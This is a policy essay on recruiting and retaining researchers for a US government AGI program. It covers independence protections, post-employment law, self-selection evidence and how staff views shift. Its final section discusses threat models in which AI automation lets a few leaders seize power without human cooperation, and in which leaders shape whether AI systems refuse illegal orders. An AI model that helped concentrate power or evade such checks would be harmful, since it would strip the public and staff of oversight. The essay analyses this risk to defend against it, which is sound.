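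An AI researcher with several offers may not wait to find out how managers use the answers. But a state program would probably approach the candidates it most wants directly, so the question would matter more for junior candidates who apply through the normal process.

### Which protections would researchers believe?

A promise of independence is worth little if the person who makes it can withdraw it. Congress could give the program's director a fixed term, but that alone might not protect the director from being dismissed. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, yet President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years.

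Congress could also allow the president to remove the director only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. However, in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that this protection was unconstitutional for the single head of an agency with substantial executive power. The head of a state AGI program might have even more power. The protection would be easier to defend for a junior official with narrow technical duties, such as the head of a testing team.

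Ordinary researchers in career posts normally have some protection against unfair dismissal. But new federal employees usually serve at least a year on probation, with few rights of appeal, so researchers would be least secure just after giving up their old jobs. In a classified program, officials could also bypass these protections by withdrawing a researcher's clearance, as Oppenheimer's case shows.

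Making an office permanent in law protects it in a different way. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) considered a bill that would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. The idea has bipartisan support. MeriTalk reports that the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte wants to make the centre permanent, and Transformer argues that the stability could help it attract talent. If the bill became law, a hostile administration could not abolish the centre without Congress, but it could still replace the director or ignore the staff.

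Rules on findings would therefore also matter. Congress could require the program to send every safety assessment, unedited, to senior members of both parties on the relevant committees within 30 days. This would work even for classified assessments. Officials could still delay them, but the opposition party would have reason to complain, as Khanna did about the missing reports on Chinese propaganda.

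Money may be the most credible protection for an individual recruit. The government could deposit the value of the shares she forfeits with an outside trustee, who would pay her the part covering her unserved time if she were dismissed without proven misconduct. In the earlier example, a researcher removed after one year of a four-year term would receive $750,000 and lose $250,000 for the year she served. The payment wouldn't save her work or her influence, but she wouldn't have to trust later officials to honour it.

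## What happens to a researcher's career after service?

Even a researcher who expected to serve a full term would want to know where she could work next. American law restricts former officials less than many people assume, and most researchers could leave a government laboratory and immediately join a frontier lab. The bigger risks are that an AGI program would impose tougher rules, or that years of secret work would make her less useful to other employers.

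### Contact with former colleagues

The main federal law on work after government service is section 207 of Title 18, which makes some contacts with officials a crime. According to *18 U.S.C. § 207*, a summary by the Office of Government Ethics, the law's seven restrictions limit what a former official may do for a new employer, but none stops anyone from accepting a job.

The broadest restriction covers every former employee of the executive branch. The Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) explains how it applies to most staff of the department, which houses the government's AI-testing centre. A former employee who took a substantial part in a contract, investigation or similar matter involving specific parties may never try to influence federal officials about it on someone else's behalf. For two years after leaving, a former supervisor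 also may not try to influence them on someone else's behalf about such matters that were under her responsibility in her last year of service.

Suppose a researcher negotiates an agreement for the government to test OpenAI's models, and then joins OpenAI. She could not call her old office to ask for easier terms, but the law allows help behind the scenes, so she could advise her new colleagues on what to ask for as long as she revealed nothing confidential.

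A stricter rule applies to people whose base pay is at least $197,220, according to the Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026). For a year, they may not ask their former agency for any official action on a new employer's behalf, even on subjects they never worked on. The rule also covers companies they own, so a researcher could not leave the program and immediately pitch her start-up to it.

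Most civil service base salaries are below the threshold, but a program that paid its researchers $300,000 to compete with frontier labs would put them all above it. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* also applies the one-year rule to some private-sector staff on loan to an agency, whatever they earn. The Office of Government Ethics can waive the rule for highly paid posts that would otherwise be too hard to fill.

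Breaking these rules can lead to up to five years in prison, but they would hardly affect someone who wants to do research rather than lobby. They cover government employees, not contractors' staff, so they generally would not apply to researchers who stayed at a private lab under contract.

### Job offers and conflicts of interest

Other rules apply before a researcher leaves. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that officials must stop working on certain matters while they negotiate for a job. Many decisions in an AGI program would affect the frontier labs she would be most likely to join, so she might have to tell her manager she was looking for work, and give up part of her job, before she had an offer.

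Only one of the general rules can stop a former official from taking a job at an American company. An official with a major role in a purchase of more than $10 million may be barred from accepting pay from the winning contractor for a year. An AGI program would buy billions of dollars' worth of compute and would need researchers to judge the bids. A researcher who hoped to work for a bidder afterwards would have good reason to refuse that task.

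Paul Christiano's case shows how much work a conflict of interest can rule out. In September 2026, while he was a senior technical adviser at the government's AI-testing centre, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. The foundation says he will step back from all government work related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Evaluating models had been a large part of his job, so the government kept him as an adviser but lost much of his most useful work. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports instead that he had left the centre, though it also describes him as still advising the Commerce Department.

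### Working for a foreign government

The strictest rules cover former intelligence staff, and Congress adopted them after the Project Raven case. In 2019 Reuters reported that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had worked on Project Raven, a secret hacking operation for the United Arab Emirates. Its targets included other governments, journalists and human rights activists. In 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to avoid prosecution for hacking and export offences.

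The law once required some former intelligence staff only to report jobs with foreign governments for up to two years, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs* describes. Congress introduced a ban in March 2022 and strengthened it that December. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, people who held certain intelligence posts may not do security-related work for any foreign government for 30 months after leaving, and may never do it for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. The ban also covers work for companies that a foreign government controls or mainly funds.

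Agency heads choose which posts the ban covers, based on how much a person knows about intelligence sources or "other exceptionally sensitive matters". Contractors can hold such posts too. An agency head can waive the ban for up to five years at a time if doing so would not harm national security. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712* describes a tougher test from 2023, under which even a waiver of the 30-month ban had to be necessary to advance American security. Congress relaxed the test in 2024.

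Whether the ban would apply to an AGI researcher depends on which office ran the program. Harris and Harris expect the Energy Department to oversee it. Most of that department is outside the intelligence community, but staff in its intelligence office can fall under the ban, according to the department's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees*. If the ban did apply, a researcher would need a waiver to do security work at Britain's AI Security Institute in the first 30 months after leaving, even though Britain is an ally. That could matter to a naturalised American who hoped to move back to London.

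| Rule | Who it covers | Effect on someone who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent contact ban | All federal employees | No lobbying officials about specific matters she worked on |
| Two-year contact ban | Supervisors | No lobbying officials about matters under her responsibility |
| One-year contact ban | People with base pay of at least $197,220, and some staff on loan from companies | No requests to her former agency for a new employer |
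| One-year pay ban | Officials with major roles in purchases over $10 million | No pay from the winning contractor |
| Foreign work ban | Designated intelligence posts | No security work for foreign governments for 30 months, or ever for six countries |

Some proposed rules are stricter. Senator Elizabeth Warren has introduced a bill to stop the largest defence contractors from hiring senior Pentagon officials for four years. It would affect an AGI researcher only if she held a senior post at the Pentagon and her next employer was one of those contractors. The "reduced freedom to leave" in Aschenbrenner's plan could affect her much more, but he doesn't define it. Existing law gives little idea of what the terms would be, so a researcher considering such a program should ask for the exact terms in writing.

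### Restrictions at private companies

Some researchers already face tougher limits from private employers. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind used non-compete clauses to keep some staff from joining rivals for months after they left. Some senior researchers had to wait a year. The company paid them while they waited, an arrangement known as garden leave. Google defended the clauses as standard.

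DeepMind can use noncompete clauses in Britain, but California refuses to enforce almost all of them. Researchers in San Francisco are therefore used to changing employers quickly. Nolan reports that in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a day of each other. Most people who had recently left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so the clauses may have delayed some of them but evidently did not stop most leavers from joining competitors.

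California's law against non-competes would protect staff of a federal program less, because Congress can override state law. A company running a remote site for the government in another state might also be able to enforce non-competes. China went further in 2025 by telling leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Why freedom to leave is valuable in advance

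Freedom to leave makes a job more attractive, even to someone who never uses it, because it limits her losses if the job goes badly. Suppose a researcher compares a five-year government post with staying at her lab, and scores each in points that could stand for money, enjoyment or the good she does. The post is equally likely to be one point a year better or one point a year worse than the lab, and she finds out which after the first year.

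The first year is worth zero on average. If the job is good, she stays and gains 4 points over the remaining years. If it is bad and she can leave freely, she returns to work as good as her old job and loses nothing more. The post's expected value is

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = +2

Now suppose that leaving means two years without work, each costing her 1.5 points. If the job is bad, she still leaves, because that costs 3 points while staying would cost 4. The expected value falls to

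0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5

| Terms of leaving | Remaining years if the job is good | Remaining years if the job is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| One idle year | +4 | −1.5 | +1.25 |
| Two idle years | +4 | −3 | +0.5 |
| Cannot leave | +4 | −4 | 0 |

The two idle years make the offer 1.5 points worse when she considers it, even though there is a 50% chance that she will never want to leave. If a point is worth $500,000 to her, the government would have to offer $750,000 more to make up for the restriction.

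The freedom to leave is also worth more when a job is more uncertain. If the job could turn out better or worse by 2 points a year instead of 1, that freedom would be worth 4 points compared with having no exit. A secret program is unusually uncertain for a recruit because she cannot read about its work or talk openly to its staff before she joins. The government could also change the program's purpose after she arrives. The program would therefore gain more than most employers from letting people leave easily.

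Restrictions have a different effect later in the term. If the researcher became unhappy when she had only two years left, she would stay, because two more bad years would lower her score by 2 points, while leaving and sitting idle for two years would lower it by 3. Her managers might then mistake her staying for satisfaction.

The government has a reason to make departing researchers wait before joining another employer, since those who move immediately may take fresh secrets with them. It could pay them while they wait, as DeepMind does. If 30 of 300 researchers left each year and each received $3 million for an idle year, the cost would be $90 million. That is less than 1 percent of the $12 billion or more that the program might spend on chips to match OpenAI's compute per researcher.

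But pay during garden leave cannot replace a year of experience. The example also depends on the lab job still being there and being just as good afterward. Someone who expects AI to take over much of her work within a few years might refuse an idle year even at full pay.

### What a researcher might lose or gain

The value of a researcher's skills after service would depend on how advanced the program was. If it fell a year behind the frontier labs, she would leave with outdated knowledge in a field where people treat a seven-month lead as important. If it was ahead, she would know things that every lab wanted but could not legally share them. The Department of Commerce reminds former staff that they may not use classified or other nonpublic information to benefit themselves or a new employer, and it gives no end date for this restriction.

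This duty could matter more to an AI researcher than all the limits on contacting officials, because it is harder to forget which training method worked than to avoid one office for a year. A cautious lab might keep her away from its most important models in case the government later accused it of using government secrets. Frontier labs constantly hire from each other despite a similar problem with trade secrets, so the problem is probably manageable for most people. Classification makes it worse, because a mistake could be a crime and the lab could not check for itself what was secret.

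She might also struggle to show what she had done. Employers usually judge researchers by papers, code and the opinions of people who worked with them. Prepublication review would limit her papers for life, and former colleagues could say she was excellent but not explain why. Some researchers might also avoid her because they disliked military work or associated her with the administration that hired her.

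A researcher might, however, leave with a security clearance, which she could not get by herself. Defence companies need cleared staff, and so do frontier labs that work on classified networks. This advantage fades, because an employer can usually reactivate a clearance without a full new investigation only within about two years of her leaving. Knowing how agencies buy and test AI would stay useful for longer. So would experience of very large training runs, if the program carried them out and shared that experience widely among its staff.

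Government work can also change what a researcher wants to do next. When Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls that view "a bad take", because he found much more room for research outside companies than he had expected. His new nonprofit will do such research, and he will keep advising the institute. His experience is encouraging, but he was already well known, and the institute let its staff publish.

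### Where government AI staff went next

AI companies have been eager to hire former officials. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. She had overseen agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Daily Beast reports that she joined Anthropic in March as head of "Beneficial Deployments". Section 207 allowed the move, though it probably bars her from lobbying the government about its agreement with Anthropic.

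OpenAI hired Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI plan, to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). It later hired Dan Driscoll, two months after he left his post as secretary of the army. Carter (2026), in *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*, describes his role as new and focused on uses of AI in national security.

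The largest count comes from the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 98 former senior Biden administration officials in the AI industry by 3 August 2026. Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the number at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta.

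These numbers show that many former officials found jobs in AI, but not how likely an official was to get one, because the project searched only for people who now work in the industry. If 1,000 comparable officials left government, about a tenth of them joined the industry, and if 5,000 left, about a fiftieth did. The project also counts lobbying groups, consultants and investors as part of the industry.

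Most of the people it describes work on policy, partnerships or sales to government, where contacts are a large part of their value. A researcher who spent five years training secret models would have fewer contacts to offer and less work to show. No study seems to follow technical staff from government AI offices into their next jobs. The British institute could provide a useful one by publishing where all its departing researchers went and how long they took to find work.

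Returning to government may be harder. The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep people who moved to AI companies out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. If one did so, a researcher who left a state program for a frontier lab might not be able to return to lead the program.

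## Who would end up joining, and with what values?

The terms of a state AGI program would affect which researchers join as well as how many. For example, a publication ban might deter most researchers who want outsiders to check the program's work, but few of those who want to beat China. Economists call this self-selection, in which the features of a job determine which kinds of people apply, accept and stay.

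### How a job sorts people

The economist A. D. Roy described the basic model in 1951, using an imaginary community whose members either hunt or fish. Each person chooses whichever pays them more. Whether the best fishermen end up fishing depends on how well each trade rewards skill, and on whether good fishermen are also good hunters.

Government pay rises less with ability than frontier lab pay does, so on money alone the most able researchers have the least reason to join. Suppose the program pays everyone $300,000 a year. A researcher who could earn $500,000 at a lab joins if she values the public work at more than $200,000 a year, but one who could earn $3 million has to value it at more than $2.7 million. The program would therefore recruit few of the most able researchers, and those who joined would be extremely committed.

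But they would have to be committed to this particular program. If the government presented the program as a race against China, a researcher who cared just as deeply about preventing a catastrophe might refuse to join at any salary.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that an organisation's staff become more alike over time. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises his account, known as attraction–selection–attrition. People are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them, organisations hire people who resemble their staff, and those who are hired but don't fit leave.

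The table applies this to 1,000 researchers, using invented numbers. The program turns nobody away, but people with different concerns join at different rates, and half of the safety-minded recruits later resign.

| Main concern | Researchers | Share who join | Recruits | Left after resignations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival | 400 | 10% | 40 | 40 |
| Safety | 400 | 2% | 8 | 4 |
| Neither | 200 | 4% | 8 | 8 |
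| Total | 1,000 | 5.6% | 56 | 52 |

Safety-minded researchers make up 40 percent of the pool but only 14 percent of the recruits, and 8 percent of the staff after the resignations. If managers then asked their staff to recommend friends, the next group of recruits might be even more one-sided.

Evidence for Schneider's account is mixed. *Personality and organizations*, by Schneider, Smith and colleagues, tested about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation had relatively similar personalities. A sample that large would reveal even a small similarity, and the result doesn't show which stage produced it. *Do People Make the Place* tested attraction alone by asking people with offers from two organisations to accept one. People who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured.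 *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no link between similarity of personality and who left.

All three studies measured personality, which may matter little to someone choosing between two ordinary companies. Opinions about whether a government should race to build AGI probably matter much more to someone deciding whether to join a state program. Values might therefore influence who joins more strongly than these studies suggest.

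### Does better pay attract the wrong people?

A government could try to attract more capable researchers by raising pay or offering a prestigious career, but this might also bring in people who care less about the public. Four studies have tested this concern or a similar one, and their findings differ.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government program hiring 350 development agents for poor and often violent districts. The program advertised a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. Applicants at the higher-wage sites had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an intelligence test, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher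 on public service motivation, so there was no sign that higher pay attracted less public-spirited applicants.

A wage one third higher also attracted 26 percent more applicants and made selected candidates 35 percent more likely to take the job, which together imply about 70 percent more recruits (1.26 × 1.35 ≈ 1.70). Each extra ten kilometres from home reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the lower wage but made almost no difference at the higher one.

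The Mexican applicants described their motives in an exam for a job they wanted, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Dal Bó and colleagues found no pattern in the answers that suggested they had. But the study did not follow recruits into the job, so it can't show whether those who claimed more public spirit served the public better.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) followed recruits into their jobs. In 2010 Zambia created a new government post for rural health workers. In half of 48 districts, chosen at random, recruitment posters promised a career that could lead to becoming a nurse or doctor. In the other half, they appealed to people who wanted to serve their community. Neither poster mentioned pay. All recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so later differences in their work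 should reflect who had applied.

The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. They also seemed less public-spirited on average, though that difference could be chance. The top-ranked applicants showed no such difference, and hiring panels mostly chose from them. Health workers recruited by the career posters made 29 percent more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25 percent lower in the areas they served.

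By 2019, only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for the training that leads to higher posts, and three had won places. An AI researcher could more easily check whether a similar promise of career advancement was true, at least if earlier recruits could talk about their jobs.

The other two studies measured honesty. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. About a third reported totals that an honest person would reach less than 1 percent of the time. Students who appeared to cheat were 6.3 percent more likely to want a government job, and students who gave less to charity in another game also preferred government work.

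Hanna and Wang tested whether the dice game predicted behavior at work by having 165 government nurses play it for sweets. Nurses who reported above-average totals were 7.1 percent more likely to be fraudulently absent from their clinics. This makes the students' results more convincing, although students who want government jobs may not get them.

*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite in Denmark. In the study, 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen guessed 40 rolls of a die. They reported each guess only after seeing the roll, so they could cheat without being caught. An honest student would be right about one time in six, so one who claimed 20 correct guesses had probably cheated on about 40 percent of the rolls. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated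 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others.

Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between a public and a private job at different rates of pay. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner (about $3,300) a month more, those who still chose the public job cheated 31 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the rest. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and it reversed when the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more.

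### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different qualities. A person can sincerely want to help the poor and still cheat in a dice game. The rewards also differed. The Mexican study varied actual wages, the Zambian study varied career prospects, and the Danish study varied hypothetical wages, while the Indian study did not vary rewards.

The alternatives to government work also differed. Danish graduates usually earn more in the private sector, so those who care most about money have better options there. In many developing countries, government jobs pay relatively well and offer more chances to take bribes. Money may therefore draw dishonest students to government in Bangalore and to finance in Copenhagen.

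The effect of higher wages on applicants' public spirit may also depend on how public spirit relates to earning power. In the model used by Dal Bó and colleagues, a person takes a government job if its wage plus the value she places on public service exceeds what she could earn elsewhere. If public spirit is unrelated to earning power, a higher wage lowers applicants' average public spirit because people need less of it to apply. If people with better outside offers are also more public-spirited, but their outside pay rises faster than the value they place on public service, a higher wage attracts applicants with more public spirit and more earning power.

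How an employer chooses among applicants also matters. Ashraf and colleagues show that someone with excellent outside offers applies only if she cares a great deal about the work, even when the job pays fairly well. An employer can therefore avoid the trade-off by picking the most able applicants, but not by hiring at random. They also cite a study of a charity job in Uganda, where the prospect of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying.

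A state AGI program would look most like the Danish case, because even generous government pay would be far below what frontier labs offer. Raising salaries from $300,000 to $750,000 would not attract someone who mainly wants money and can earn $3 million elsewhere. It might attract weaker researchers for whom $750,000 would be a raise, but a program that tested ability well could turn them down. The government could therefore probably pay more without ending up with much less public-spirited researchers.

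The attraction of power is a greater worry than the attraction of pay, because a program close to building AGI could draw people who want control over it, as government jobs in India may draw people who want bribes. None of the four studies tested whether power attracts such people, and their participants, who were students and rural job-seekers, had far less at stake than a frontier researcher would.

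### Are public employees more cautious?

People often assume that government attracts those who dislike risk. *Public Sector Employees* (Buurman et al., 2012) tested this in the Netherlands by letting people who had completed a large survey choose a gift certificate, a lottery ticket or a donation to charity as their reward. Public employees were less likely than private ones to choose the lottery ticket. Early in their careers they were also more likely to choose the donation, but this difference disappeared with years of service and eventually reversed.

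The evidence from students is weaker. In Denmark, students who chose one of the two riskiest lotteries were 5.9 percentage points less likely to prefer public administration, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who ranked job security highly were no more likely than others to prefer public administration. Hanna and Wang found no difference in attitudes to risk between Indian students who wanted government jobs and those who wanted private ones.

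Government jobs usually appeal to cautious people because they offer job security. A state AGI program would offer much less of it, since a recruit might give up valuable shares for a post she could lose after an election. The program might therefore attract people who are unusually willing to take risks with their careers.

Researchers' attitudes to personal risk are weak evidence of how they would treat risks to everyone else. A researcher who resigns from a frontier lab over safety takes a large personal risk because she wants to reduce the danger to the world. Another might want a safe job and a pension but think that fears of an AI catastrophe are silly. A program would have to ask its staff about AI directly to learn how cautious they were about it.

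### Which terms would attract cautious people?

Limits on leaving would put off doubters most. In the previous section's example of a five-year post, a researcher who thought the job equally likely to turn out good or bad lost 2 points if she could not leave. A researcher who is 90 percent sure it will be good loses only 0.4 points, because she sees a 10 percent chance of being stuck in a job that leaves her 4 points worse off. The doubter loses five times as much as the enthusiast, so the program would end up with mostly enthusiasts.

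Secrecy would probably most strongly deter people who want outsiders to be able to find the program's mistakes. Talk of a race to AGI would appeal to people worried about China and put off those who think racing is the main danger. Large amounts of compute and quick decisions would attract people impatient to build AGI, though the compute could also attract safety researchers, who need it too.

A government could attract more safety-minded researchers by giving staff the power to stop a training run, creating an independent board or letting people leave freely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such terms raised the share of these researchers who join from 2 percent to 6 percent, but put off a quarter of the recruits worried about a rival. The program would then have 30 people worried about a rival, 24 worried about safety and 8 worried about neither. Its staff would grow from 56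 to 62, and 39 percent would be safety-minded. Terms that annoy the program's keenest supporters could therefore still enlarge it.

### How the work changes people

Even if a program recruited people with varied views, those views might change after they joined. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear campaigner, spent time in the late 1980s with scientists who designed nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he describes both liberals and conservatives, including some who had opposed the Vietnam War. Many had come for interesting physics, good equipment and better pay than universities offered, and few had joined out of enthusiasm for nuclear weapons.

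Gusterson found that nuclear weapons scientists became comfortable with the work after they joined. Secrecy made it hard to discuss their jobs with outsiders, while colleagues taught them to see the weapons as a way to prevent war. Taking part in a nuclear test served as a kind of initiation, after which a scientist had more standing and more confidence in the weapons.

His account suggests that gradually adopting colleagues' values after joining mattered more than selection for hawkish views. But people with strong objections had probably never applied, and most of the people he met had stayed. They were also recalling what they had thought years earlier, and he had no records from the time to check their memories against.

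The Zambian experiment kept such a record. On arrival, Ashraf and colleagues gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among possible benefits of the job. Those who had seen the career poster put 38 percent more beans on career opportunities than the others. When the recruits repeated the exercise 22 months later, after a year of training and some months of work, this difference had gone. Recruits from the community-service districts now gave career opportunities 27 percent more weight and service to the community 15 percent less. They had mainly learned a new fact about the job, so this is a milder change than the one Gusterson describes, but it shows that recruits' stated reasons can shift within two years.

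In the example of 52 remaining staff, if two of the four safety-minded researchers came to agree with their colleagues, only 4 percent of the staff would still be safety-minded. A survey taken at that point could not show how much recruitment, resignations and changed minds each contributed to the fall from 40 percent. To separate these causes, the program would have to question people when it made them an offer and again each year, including those who refused or left.

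### What a less varied staff might miss

Suppose that five randomly chosen staff members review each of a program's training plans, and that safety-minded researchers are the most likely to notice certain dangers. The table shows how often such a panel would include them.

| Staff | Safety-minded share | At least one on the panel | At least two on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the original pool | 40% | 92% | 66% |
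| The 56 recruits | 14% | 55% | 14% |
| The 52 who remain | 8% | 34% | 4% |

The last column matters because people find it hard to disagree alone. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, students often went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers about the length of a line. With one ally in the group, they went along only about a quarter as often. Engineers discussing a dangerous system have both more reason to speak up and more to lose than those students did.

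A manager could avoid the problem by putting safety-minded staff on every panel. But with only four of them, each would have little time for other work, and colleagues might start to treat their objections as routine. A program staffed only by safety researchers would also miss some mistakes, such as weak protection against theft, that people worried about a rival would catch.

Jackson and Chung review research that links diverse staffs to more conflict, weaker cohesion and higher turnover, but also to more innovation and better strategic decisions. One study they describe found that visible differences such as gender affected new teams most, while differences in attitude mattered more as teams spent longer together. Disagreements about AI risk might therefore grow more disruptive over the life of a program. A uniform staff would probably work faster, but this is an advantage only if they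 are pursuing the right goals.

### Would automation leave few people able to object?

Staff can restrain their leaders only while the leaders need them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was reinstated within days. Investors and Microsoft also put pressure on the board, but OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff. The employees could have used the same leverage to oppose a leader.

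Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report, that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers, a few leaders could carry on without them. In a state AGI program, the remaining safety-minded staff could then no longer slow the work by resigning.

The companies do intend to automate research. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same month, Dario Amodei said Claude was writing 90 percent of the code on many of Anthropic's teams. But he added that such a company usually needs just as many engineers, because each can get more done. The rapid growth in research staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, shown in the Zeki Data figures cited earlier, fits that view.

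Automation has therefore not yet reduced the number of people who could object. But headcount is an imperfect measure of their power, because a company may employ more people while depending less on each of them. Headcount also reflects how much money the labs have raised.

How much power staff keep will depend on which tasks still need people. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the research and 30 percent of the human staff resign. If the human and automated work can proceed separately, the program loses only 3 percent of its output (0.1 × 0.3). If every project needs a person to choose the experiments or check the results, it could lose as much as 30 percent. The people who do these tasks might have more power than before, until AI can do them too.

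Automation would also reduce the number of witnesses. If 300 people know about an abuse and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 99.8 percent (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰). If only ten people know, the chance falls to about 18 percent. A program could train its AI systems to refuse illegal orders or report them, but the leaders who might give such orders would also control the training.

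Leaders might still need a few researchers for a long time, and could choose them for loyalty. Ten senior researchers who all joined to beat China would be a much weaker check on those leaders than ten who joined for different reasons, so selection would matter more as the staff shrank. Researchers who want outside oversight have the best chance of getting it while the program still needs a research staff of several hundred.
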